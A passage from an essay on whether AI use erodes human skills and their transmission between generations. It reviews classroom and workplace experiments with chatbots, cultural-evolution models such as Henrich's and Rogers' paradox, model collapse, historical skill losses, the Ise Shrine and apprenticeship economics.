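Park and colleagues predict from simulations that making people do 20 per cent of tasks without AI would preserve 92 per cent more skill than their baseline. It is unclear from their own data whether 20 per cent is enough. They fitted the equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption to stand for D, and estimated that learning was 3.25 times as fast as forgetting. By the formula above, 20 per cent would be too little at that ratio. But the confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 9.5, so 20 per cent might be plenty. School scores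 also change for many reasons besides the internet, and surgeons and accountants may learn and forget at quite different speeds.

Sailors can find their position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon and looking up the results in tables. The US Naval Academy dropped this skill from its required curriculum after satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. The first new lessons took only a few hours, which is enough to explain the principle but probably not to make anyone a reliable navigator in bad weather.

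The tables for celestial navigation were still in print, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so the Navy, unlike the makers of Fogbank, did not have to rediscover the method.

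## Skills that learners never acquire

The US Navy could bring back celestial navigation because other people had kept learning and teaching it. A skill that a whole generation never learns is harder to bring back. Former experts can often relearn a skill quickly, but people who never learned it lack that advantage, cannot pass it on, and may not know it is missing.

When newcomers stop learning a skill, the loss can also go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years and the same number of people join and retire each year. Current practitioners can all work without AI and never forget how, but from now on no newcomer learns to. After five years, seven out of eight practitioners still have the skill, and a survey would show little decline. After 20 years only half have it, and after 40 years nobody does.

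In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) calls the formation of new skills society's "recovery mechanism" during technological change. She argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population, because usage data show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. Experiments can test people without AI, but only in small groups and mostly for short periods.

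### A chatbot in maths lessons

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of two chatbots on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook, others with a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4, and a third group with a guided version. The researchers had supplied the guided version with correct solutions and common mistakes and instructed it to give hints instead of answers.

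In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils with a plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils without AI, and pupils with a guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as them. According to an earlier version of the paper, pupils without AI averaged 32 points out of 100 in the exam, so the plain chatbot lowered scores by only about five points.

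The plain chatbot also often got the maths wrong. Pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it this message themselves, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that pupils had mainly used it as a crutch and missed the work that would have taught them, because its errors did not seem to explain the pupils' poor exam results. Each exam problem matched a practice problem, and pupils with the chatbot did not do significantly worse on the exam problems whose counterparts it had often got logically wrong. The pupils didn't notice that they had learned less, and thought they had learned as much as anyone else.

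The exam came minutes after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show what pupils remembered a month later. Practice scores also counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to get answers any way they could.

### Giving up sooner

Learners who get used to quick answers might also give up sooner on hard problems. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three trials of about 15 minutes each. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People who had had access to it solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while those who never had it solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

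The gap in that trial is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying from the AI. The second trial used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap was smaller, at 71 against 77 per cent. In the third, on reading comprehension, it was 76 against 89 per cent.

People who had used AI did worse without it in all three trials. The evidence that they were also less persistent is weaker. They skipped more problems in the reading trial (8 per cent against 1 per cent), but in the second trial, the largest, the difference was 10 per cent against 7 per cent and not statistically significant. Their pay also didn't depend on their answers, so someone who gave up on a fraction problem might still persist with a problem that matters to them.

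In the second trial, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, well above the 77 per cent in the group without AI, although both groups had done the same work unaided. These two groups must have differed in some other way, such as motivation, and the people who asked for hints may likewise have differed from those who asked for answers.

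Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that unaided work feels harder than before and they turn to AI again. This would be serious if it continued through years of schooling, but the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. The participants had also learned fractions long before, so the fraction trials provide direct evidence about effort and practice, but only indirect evidence about learning fractions for the first time.

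### Programmers and essay writers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assistant had not made its users significantly faster. Those who asked it to explain the code it had produced did better than those who handed over the task. With only 26 people in each group, comparisons between styles of use are only suggestive, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, before anyone had used the library in real work.

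*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a much-publicised study of essay writing, is harder to interpret. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues divided 54 people into groups who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brain activity as they wrote, using electrodes on the scalp (EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the activity in different brain regions is related. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members failed to quote correctly from the essay they had just handed in. Only 18 people took part in a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users again showed weaker connectivity than people who were used to writing unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this a "cognitive debt".

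EEG can't show that people have become worse writers, because weak connectivity during a task may only mean that a person is doing less at that moment, as expected when ChatGPT is writing the essay. In the last session, the former ChatGPT users wrote without help for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already practised this in earlier sessions. Practice alone could explain the difference, and with about nine people in each group, so could chance. People's failure to remember their own essays is easier to interpret and fits the other experiments, but it shows only that they hadn't taken in the text.

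### Trials in which people learned more with AI

Other experiments have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about and write an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. About half could use ordinary ChatGPT, which had not been told to withhold answers. Immediately afterwards, the students took a test without AI. The group that had no access to ChatGPT averaged 56.3 per cent, and the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the lead was 3.9 points. If AI had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time.

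Students in the group with AI broke the rules more often during the test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a fifth of the first gain. A week later, everyone wrote another essay without AI, and nobody broke the rules. The students who had had access to AI in the first session wrote somewhat better essays, though again chance could explain the difference.

In a pooled analysis of 14 earlier trials that gave people AI to learn with and then tested them without it, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

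The largest of the new trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), followed 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. The researchers invited university teachers to design their own AI tools and chose at random which classes would get them first. The teachers built unlimited practice problems, coaches that asked questions, and role-plays in which students interviewed a simulated client. The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams. AI raised scores by 0.26 or 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the method of calculation, though the confidence interval for the smaller figure runs from 0.02 to 0.51.

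This is the best evidence so far that students can learn more with AI over a whole term. But besides AI, the treatment included a teacher who had volunteered to rethink the course with technical help from the research team, which might have improved the course even without AI. The trial was also too small to show which tools worked, and most classes taught applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis, so it provides little evidence about history or philosophy.

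People also seem able to learn from AI at work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). The software suggested replies during chats, and agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour with it. During outages, agents who had been using the software still worked faster than they had before it arrived. They had apparently learned from the suggestions, perhaps because they had to read each one, decide whether to send it and see how the customer reacted. But the outages were short, and handling a chat quickly is a narrower skill than understanding the product.

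Beginners may not benefit from AI in the same way in every job. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about a draft.

### Effort, time and the final test

The results conflict less than they seem to. Students learn from an essay or a set of problems largely by doing the work themselves. Contractor and Reyes model a student who values both knowledge and a good essay, and who divides effort between research and writing. Both activities produce knowledge, and writing also produces the essay. If AI explains the reading, the student learns more from each minute of research, but if AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves it, so the student puts less effort into both research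 and writing and learns less.

The students' chat logs fit this. About 61 per cent of those who used AI had it only explain or help, and a week later they still scored somewhat above the group without access. Another 9 per cent had it do the work. Graders rated their first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better than anyone else's. This group was only about seven students, and they had chosen to use AI this way.

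Random assignment gives better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave everyone the same AI but steered some learners away from having it do the work, for instance by making them take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six. In one of the other two, a tutor designed to guide students did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, students who received written advice pasted questions less often, but their exam scores did not rise.

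The results also depend on whether pupils take the final test without AI. The Turkish pupils did 48 per cent better than their classmates while they could still use the plain chatbot, and a study that had stopped there would have reported a success. A worker who will always have AI may care only about the aided score, but only the unaided score is evidence of what a generation can pass on. Even unaided tests usually measure whether people can use a method, not whether they can explain why it works.

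The remaining difference is how long students worked. Most of the American undergraduates used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI spent about as long as those without, probably because the laboratory offered little else to do. Their pay also depended partly on how well they did. At home, students can use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the AI users who lost exam marks were mostly those who finished their homework fastest. Those who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same.

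Records from ALEKS, an American online maths platform, suggest that many students finish early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which are harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 per cent for high-school pupils and 9 per cent for middle-school pupils, with no detectable change for ten-year-olds. In placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when nobody was supervising.

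In supervised tests, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly also fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. Students who would otherwise have got 60 per cent right would get about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because students were asking a chatbot.

Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and the students whose time they measured were not the ones whose test answers they analysed. They estimated the fall in supervised scores from 6,698 answers, and the confidence interval runs from a 2 per cent to a 44 per cent fall in the odds of a correct answer. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of a reason other than AI use why students would become faster only after November 2022, and only on unsupervised problems that they can paste into a chatbot.

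AI can raise what a student learns per minute while lowering the number of minutes spent studying, so the findings from trials with fixed study time and from records of ordinary homework can both be correct. No one knows which effect is larger over a whole education. The ALEKS records go back to 2015, but they cover only about three years since ChatGPT's release, and they show changes across groups of students rather than in individuals.

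The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the effects of AI on learning did not differ significantly with the length of the course of study or the version of the AI model. This is slight evidence against the idea that harm builds up over time. But no study it included could have lasted more than a few years, and students may behave differently in a supervised trial than at home.

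### Tutors that hold back the answer

One remedy is to give learners an AI that makes them do the work. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which maths scores rose by 17 per cent among those given hints and worked solutions written by ChatGPT, and by 2 per cent among those given no help. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from a class based on discussion and problem-solving.

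Bastani's guided tutor removed nearly all the harm of the plain chatbot, but pupils who had it did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook, although they believed they had. Getting an AI to hold back answers is also difficult. One teacher in the trial by Li and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, and the AI still gave answers away.

A greater difficulty is that learners have to choose the tutor over an ordinary chatbot. In Turkey, staff watched the pupils to make sure they used nothing else, but most students have no such supervision. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites a survey in which 46 per cent of American science and engineering students said they used AI as a shortcut to answers, while 54 per cent said they used it to support their own reasoning.

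Developers could make ordinary chatbots hold back more, but users may not like it. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a position paper from Google, point out that developers train chatbots largely on people's ratings of single conversations. A user who wants to finish an assignment will probably rate an answer above a hint, even if the hint would prepare her better for the exam. So guided tutors work best where a school also controls the conditions, for instance by holding paper exams that count for more than homework. The trial across 19 universities had such exams, which gave students a good reason to use the tools for practice.

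### The record on calculators

Schools faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s, when pocket calculators reached classrooms and many parents and teachers expected children to stop learning arithmetic. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average pupils improved them. But in fourth grade, at about age nine, sustained use seemed to hold pupils back. In 2003, Aimee Ellington analysed 54 later studies and found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills, although the benefits were less consistent when pupils took tests without one.

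Rismanchian and colleagues argue that calculators did not do the kind of damage their study found, since a pupil using one still has to plan the solution. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. Suppose a coat costs $34 after a 15 per cent discount, and the question is what it cost before. The right method is to divide 34 by 0.85, which gives $40. A pupil who instead adds 15 per cent to 34 gets $39.10. A calculator will do either sum, so the pupil has to understand the question well enough to choose the right one, whereas a chatbot can answer if the pupil just gives it the question.

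The result for nine-year-olds also fits this explanation. Lessons at that age are meant to teach multiplication and division, so the calculator replaced the effort pupils needed to learn them, whereas for older pupils it replaced work they had already learned to do. A chatbot can replace the effort needed for learning at almost any age and in almost any subject, including writing an argument or finding the flaw in someone else's.

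The calculator is the only case here that spans generations. Children who learned with calculators in the 1980s have since become teachers, and schools still teach arithmetic, partly by having students do it by hand first and keeping calculators out of some exams. These rules were fairly easy to design because schools knew which skill the calculator replaced and at what age children learned it. To do the same with chatbots, schools would have to decide in every subject which work students must first be able to do alone.

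## How knowledge passes between generations and how it is lost

Children still learn arithmetic by hand because schools decided they should. The argument's fourth premise is that without such practice, the next generation does not receive a skill in usable form. Researchers in cultural evolution study how skills and ideas spread, change and disappear as people learn from one another, and some have worked out mathematically when a skill should survive.

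### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, describes a population in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, such as the best maker of fishing nets. Most end up less skilled than the expert, because they can't learn everything the expert knows by watching. But a few do better than the expert through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

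The model has three quantities. N is the number of learners, α is the typical loss in copying, and β measures how widely the learners' results spread. Average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best of N learners is about β ln N above the average learner. The people who copy that person end up, on average, α − 0.577β below them. (The 0.577 is there because a few unusually good copies pull the average above the typical result.) Skill grows if the best learner's lead is larger than the average loss in copying.

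Suppose α is 7 and β is 1. The average copy then falls 6.42 short of the best person, so the best person has to be more than 6.42 above average for average skill to rise. That takes about 616 learners, since ln 616 ≈ 6.42. With 1,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.5 per generation, and with 300 it falls by about 0.7. A harder skill with an α of 8 needs 1,674 learners. A population that shrank from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would start to lose the harder skill while still improving at the easier one.

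If a million people study a subject and 99 per cent of them give it up, the remaining 10,000 are still far above the threshold when α is 7, and skill keeps growing. If 99.95 per cent gave up, leaving 500, skill would slowly decline. Because the threshold is a number of people rather than a share of the population, a large society in this model can keep a subject alive after almost everyone has abandoned it. But the model tracks only the skill of those who still learn the subject, and the other 990,000 people in the first case know nothing about it. Specialised subjects are also much closer to any threshold. For example, only a few people are rewriting the classification of finite simple groups.

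These figures are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that experiments with ancient tools would one day yield values of α and β, and nobody has measured them for geometry or constitutional law. The threshold is very sensitive to these values. Raising α from 7 to 12 increases it from 616 learners to about 91,000.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People reached the island on foot from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net.

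Some of the difference seems to come from losses. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones both disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and European visitors later reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools got slightly better over the same period.

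Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical craft, and argued that this was too few to maintain the hardest skills. He rejected the explanation that bows, fishing nets and barbed spears were no use in a cold, wet climate, because the people of Tierra del Fuego, where it is colder, had all three. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

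The anthropologist Dwight Read disagreed. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he asked whether the Tasmanians' technology was simply adequate for their needs, and Read (2012) concluded that data from Tasmania and Oceania did not support the model. In *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* (accepted in 2018), Read and Andersson argue that the model works only if the best individuals are implausibly skilled. They think hunter-gatherers make more elaborate tools where failing to find food is more dangerous, regardless of population size.

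Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the Tasmanian evidence. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians went on making more difficult things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. If so, they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Henrich, however, described the canoes as crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled along. He also conceded that the early fish bones might have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians had never fished.

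Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Six found no link between population size and technological complexity. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that these studies counted the people in each group, whereas the model concerns everyone who shares knowledge, including neighbouring groups. Henrich had defined population size this way from the start, but this definition makes the theory harder to test because researchers have to reconstruct who learned from whom.

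Vaesen and colleagues and Henrich and colleagues also disagree about whom people copy. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small societies in which children learn mainly from their parents, and show that if children learn only from their parents, population size makes no difference. Henrich and colleagues answer that people typically learn from their parents first and then switch to someone visibly better. In the 2004 model, if only some people copy the best person, the population gains or loses skill more slowly, but the population size needed to maintain skill stays the same. This assumes that children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, only those who copy the best person can keep up the top level of skill. If one person in ten does so, the population needs roughly ten times as many learners as it would if everyone did.

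Vaesen and colleagues raise another objection, which is more relevant to modern societies. People can make up for a shortage of gifted teachers by practising more, and larger societies have specialists, who master a few difficult tasks because they don't have to learn the rest. Specialisation reduces the number of learners in each field but gives them much more time to practise. A society might therefore preserve mathematics better with 1,000 professionals than with 100,000 people who study it for an hour a week.

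In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said little in the theory depended on it. Given these objections, Tasmania is weak evidence that a shrinking pool of learners causes a loss of skill. It is also the only case here that covers thousands of years.

### The Polar Inuit and laboratory generations

A loss in north-western Greenland is easier to interpret. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit, a small and isolated people. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows or fishing spears, and they stopped building the long entrance passages that kept their snow houses warm. They still needed all of these, and the materials had not disappeared. About forty years later, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make kayaks and bows again.

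This supports the fourth premise, since a break in practice of a generation or two was enough to lose skills that people badly wanted. But the epidemic killed many experts at once, while the feared loss from AI would be gradual and leave time to notice. The Polar Inuit also had no written instructions. They recovered the skills quickly once they met people who had kept them up.

A society may sometimes recover a lost skill without outside teachers. Henrich gives the example of the Banks Islands in the Pacific, whose inhabitants lost the ability to build canoes. By the mid-nineteenth century, people on the largest island were gradually regaining it, though their canoes were still too crude for travel beyond the local islands. The account comes from W. H. R. Rivers, who collected such cases in 1912, and Henrich admits that it lacks detail.

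In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues published a controlled experiment on whether having more people to learn from helps groups keep and improve skills. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people played a computer game in which they first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could later learn from other members of their group. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep making both tools.

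Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues later ran experiments in which participants passed skills down through ten laboratory generations. Performance on an image-editing task improved steadily across generations when each person learned from five members of the previous generation, but not when each learned from only one. In a second experiment, the first generation was trained to tie difficult knots, and the skill declined faster in later generations when each learner had only one teacher.

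Henrich and colleagues describe such experiments as tests by independent researchers, but Derex and Muthukrishna, who ran some of them, also co-wrote the group's reply to Vaesen. In 2010, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen found that larger groups were no better at making paper aeroplanes. A laboratory generation also lasts only minutes, and the participants have no stake in keeping the skill. The results make it plausible that having more people to learn from protects a difficult skill, but they can't show how many people a real profession needs.

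### Rogers' paradox

People in Henrich's model acquire some of an expert's skill by copying, but someone who defers to an expert may get only the answer. A 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers is closer to deference, because people in it copy what others do without learning how to work it out themselves.

Suppose farmers must choose which variety of wheat to plant, and the best variety changes in one season out of 20. Planting the best variety is worth 1. A farmer can always identify it by running a trial, but this costs 0.3, which leaves 0.7. Copying what a random neighbour planted last season costs nothing, and it works if the neighbour was right and the best variety hasn't changed since.

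When nearly everyone runs trials, a farmer who copies is right 95 per cent of the time and earns 0.95. Others notice and start copying too. As copying spreads, more farmers copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when it is right only 70 per cent of the time, because it then earns no more than running a trial. Everyone now earns 0.7, the same as before anyone copied. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. Even when copying is easier than running a trial, it need not make a population better off in the long run, because copiers don't keep track of change. By a formula in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026), about 12 per cent of these farmers would still be running trials, and the other 88 per cent would depend on them.

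People can escape the paradox by copying first and learning for themselves only when the copy fails, a strategy that Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda called critical social learning in 2007. Suppose a farmer can test a neighbour's variety for 0.05 and pays for a full trial only if it does badly. Le calculates that average earnings then settle at about 0.93. With these figures, checking must cost less than 0.21 for farmers to earn more than they would by running a trial every time.

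People must also be able to tell when a copy has failed. A farmer can see a poor harvest, but Leah, who followed a machine's moral advice in the earlier example, had no comparable way to recognise a bad answer.

The paradox applies less to mathematics, because a valid proof stays valid. It applies more to knowledge about institutions. A government may find new ways to pressure judges, and citizens who only repeat what earlier generations said about independent courts may not recognise those methods.

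### Adding an AI system to the population

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates a population whose members can also learn from an AI system. Using the system carries no penalty, and after each round its knowledge becomes the average of what everyone in the population knows. In the long run, the population does no better than one in which everyone learns alone.

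Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. One was to make the AI unavailable whenever people were more likely to succeed by learning for themselves. People used the AI much less, but the population's long-run knowledge did not improve. Another was to let people see the AI's answer and then, if it was wrong, learn for themselves. This did help, though less when the world was changing very fast.

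An AI that learns directly from the world, and not only from people, can also resolve the paradox. In the simulations, it greatly improved the population's knowledge if its own learning required few resources and usually succeeded. If it often reached wrong conclusions, it made things worse, unless people checked its answers. Real systems already do some learning from the world, for example by running code to see whether it works. The basic simulation therefore underestimates how much systems can help when they can discover things people don't know.

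Another version adds deskilling. Each time someone learns from the AI, their chance of succeeding alone falls by a tenth, so after seven uses it is less than half its original value. Even a population of critical learners then ended up with less knowledge than it would have had without deskilling. When people could also learn from each other, which took more effort, they gradually turned away from the AI and kept a high level of knowledge. Phasing out the AI had a similar effect.

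The simulation may make this recovery too easy. Its successful strategies spread because agents who use them survive more often, whereas the Turkish pupils who learned less with a chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. Each agent also starts with a full ability to learn, however dependent the previous generation was. The model therefore covers people who lose a skill but not people who never acquire one.

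### Model collapse

AI systems can also lose knowledge by copying. Language models trained on the output of earlier models lose rare words and facts first, and their own output becomes less varied. Researchers call this model collapse. Le argues that it combines the two problems above, because copies lose something, as in Henrich's model, and go out of date, as in Rogers'.

Le trained simple word-prediction models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, with each new model learning from text produced by the one before. A rare word that happened not to appear in one generation's text could not be copied into the next, and after twelve generations only 20 per cent of the rare words were left in the training text. When a tenth of each generation's text came from the original book, 49 per cent were left, and when half of it did, 86 per cent were left. A calculation that treated the loss as pure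 chance closely predicted all these results.

To study outdated copies, Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each one a city, and trained a small language model on sentences about them. In the fastest-changing version, each person had a 40 per cent chance of moving between model generations. When 30 per cent of the training text was new and accurate, and each model built on the previous one, the models named a person's former city 21 per cent of the time. Models trained only on new text did so at most 3 per cent of the time. But when nobody moved, models that built on their predecessors named the correct city more often than those trained only on new text.

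In Le's last model, the supply of new text depends on people. Everyone either finds things out for themselves, which lowers their payoff, or asks the AI, and what they write trains the next version. If finding out lowers everyone's payoff by 0.3, as it did for the farmers, the AI ends up right 70 per cent of the time and people are no better off than without it. If half the training text comes directly from AI, the share of people who must keep finding things out doubles, from about 12 to 25 per cent. Some people have to keep finding things out even if the world never changes. Their share is 19 per cent, according to the formula, if each round of copying loses a tenth of the facts.

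Le's model connects model collapse with the loss of human skill. In the model, the AI's long-run accuracy depends on how hard it is for people to find things out for themselves. If people lose the skill and the model's measure of this difficulty doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the AI's accuracy falls from 70 to 40 per cent, although its design has not changed.

Le's result is less bleak when learning costs vary between people. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and 30 per cent of the training text written by AI, average earnings were 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI. The people who found learning hardest gained most.

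The people in this model are simulated, and the largest language model Le trained had 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Developers can also keep old human writing. When Le kept all the text from earlier generations, the word-prediction models lost no rare words. An archive can therefore prevent the first kind of collapse, but it can't supply facts nobody has discovered yet.

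### Writing, search and AI teachers

Henrich's model describes people who learn only from each other, so if every living expert gets worse, the next generation has nobody better to copy. With writing, learners can also copy people who have died, as modern mathematicians did when they read Babylonian tablets. Search engines let someone in a small town find the best explanation anywhere, so the model's population, N, can include people who will never meet.

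A good AI teacher could reduce the copying loss, α, much further. If α falls from 7 to 3.5 while β stays at 1, the threshold drops from 616 learners to 19. A subject could then survive with about 3 per cent of the learners it used to need. This is the best reason to doubt that the fourth premise will hold in a society with AI.

But AI may also change β. In Henrich's model, skill improves because learners interpret the same expert differently and a few improve on what the expert does. If everyone learns from the same system and makes the same mistakes, β falls. Halving β while α stays at 7 would raise the threshold from 616 to about 675,000. If AI halved both, the threshold would not change.

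Nobody knows which effect will be larger. It probably depends on how people use the systems, since a student who argues with a chatbot may think of more ideas than one who reads a textbook alone. N could also fall because people see less reason to learn, and better teaching wouldn't help those who never start. The model treats N as given, so it can't predict whether that will happen.

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued in *Machine culture* (2023) that machines now take part in cultural evolution. Recommendation software influences whom people copy, chatbots pass on knowledge, and other programs produce new strategies, pictures and scientific results. The most skilled performer in Henrich's model might therefore be a machine. People can learn from it if they can follow how it reaches its results. If they only receive its answers, they are more like Rogers' copiers and do not acquire its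 skill.

### Rebuilding the Ise Shrine

A society can also preserve a skill by practising it before it is needed. At Ise in Japan, carpenters have rebuilt the wooden buildings of the Grand Shrine about every 20 years since 690, each time on a plot beside the old ones. Other craftspeople remake the shrine's treasures, including its textiles and swords. The 62nd rebuilding was in 2013, and the next is due in 2033.

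The shrine is rebuilt every 20 years, so a carpenter can help as an apprentice at 20, lead the work at 40 and advise at 60. Each rebuilding therefore includes people who have done it before. If the interval were 80 years, each generation would have to rely on drawings and on the old building. The makers of Fogbank had no such schedule and lost their process in less than 20 years.

The schedule broke down during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the main rebuildings stopped for more than 120 years. Nobody who had worked on the last one was alive when they resumed. Most of the skills survived elsewhere because Japanese carpenters had kept building in wood. Historians think some details of the design have changed over the centuries.

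The 2013 rebuilding cost more than 50 billion yen, and people pay to keep to the schedule because of their religious beliefs. A society that wanted to preserve the ability to audit a tax system or prove a theorem by hand would need another reason to pay people for work that machines already do well.

For theories, the nearest equivalent to rebuilding a shrine is a school in which every class proves the Pythagorean theorem again. This costs far less, but repetition alone may pass on only the procedure, as Husserl complained of the geometry lessons of his day. A pupil can recite a proof accurately without understanding the reasons behind it, just as a carpenter can copy a joint without knowing why it is shaped that way. To find out whether the pupil understands the reasons, the teacher has to change the problem.

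## Apprenticeship when firms automate junior work

The Ise Shrine pays carpenters to practise, but in most professions newcomers learn while doing work that clients pay for. A first-year lawyer may spend months reading contracts for unusual clauses. The firm bills the client for her hours, and she learns from the partner in charge which clauses are dangerous. If software reads the contracts instead, the client still gets the review, but the firm has less reason to employ her. A profession could lose knowledge this way, as the fourth premise implies, without anyone deciding to stop teaching.

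### Why novices pay with their work

A law partner's sense of which contract clauses are dangerous is mostly tacit, so a junior lawyer has to work with the partner to learn it. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a competitor can hire the worker afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers get round this by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. A law firm can charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, and so recover the cost of training her before she leaves.

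A novice whose routine work had lost its value could in principle pay for her training with money, but most beginners have little money and can offer mainly their work. An airline can make a new pilot repay the cost of a simulator course if she leaves early, because a court can check whether the course took place. A law firm would find it harder to enforce such an agreement, because a court can't check how much judgement a partner has passed on. If a young lawyer borrowed to pay for her training and defaulted, the bank couldn't repossess that judgement, and the firm couldn't easily claim a share of what she later earned elsewhere.

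### Ide's model of experts and novices

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models the effects of this on a whole economy. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices all start out the same, but experts differ in skill. Each expert can run one project made up of routine tasks. Machines do some of the tasks, and the expert hires novices for the rest. A novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert.

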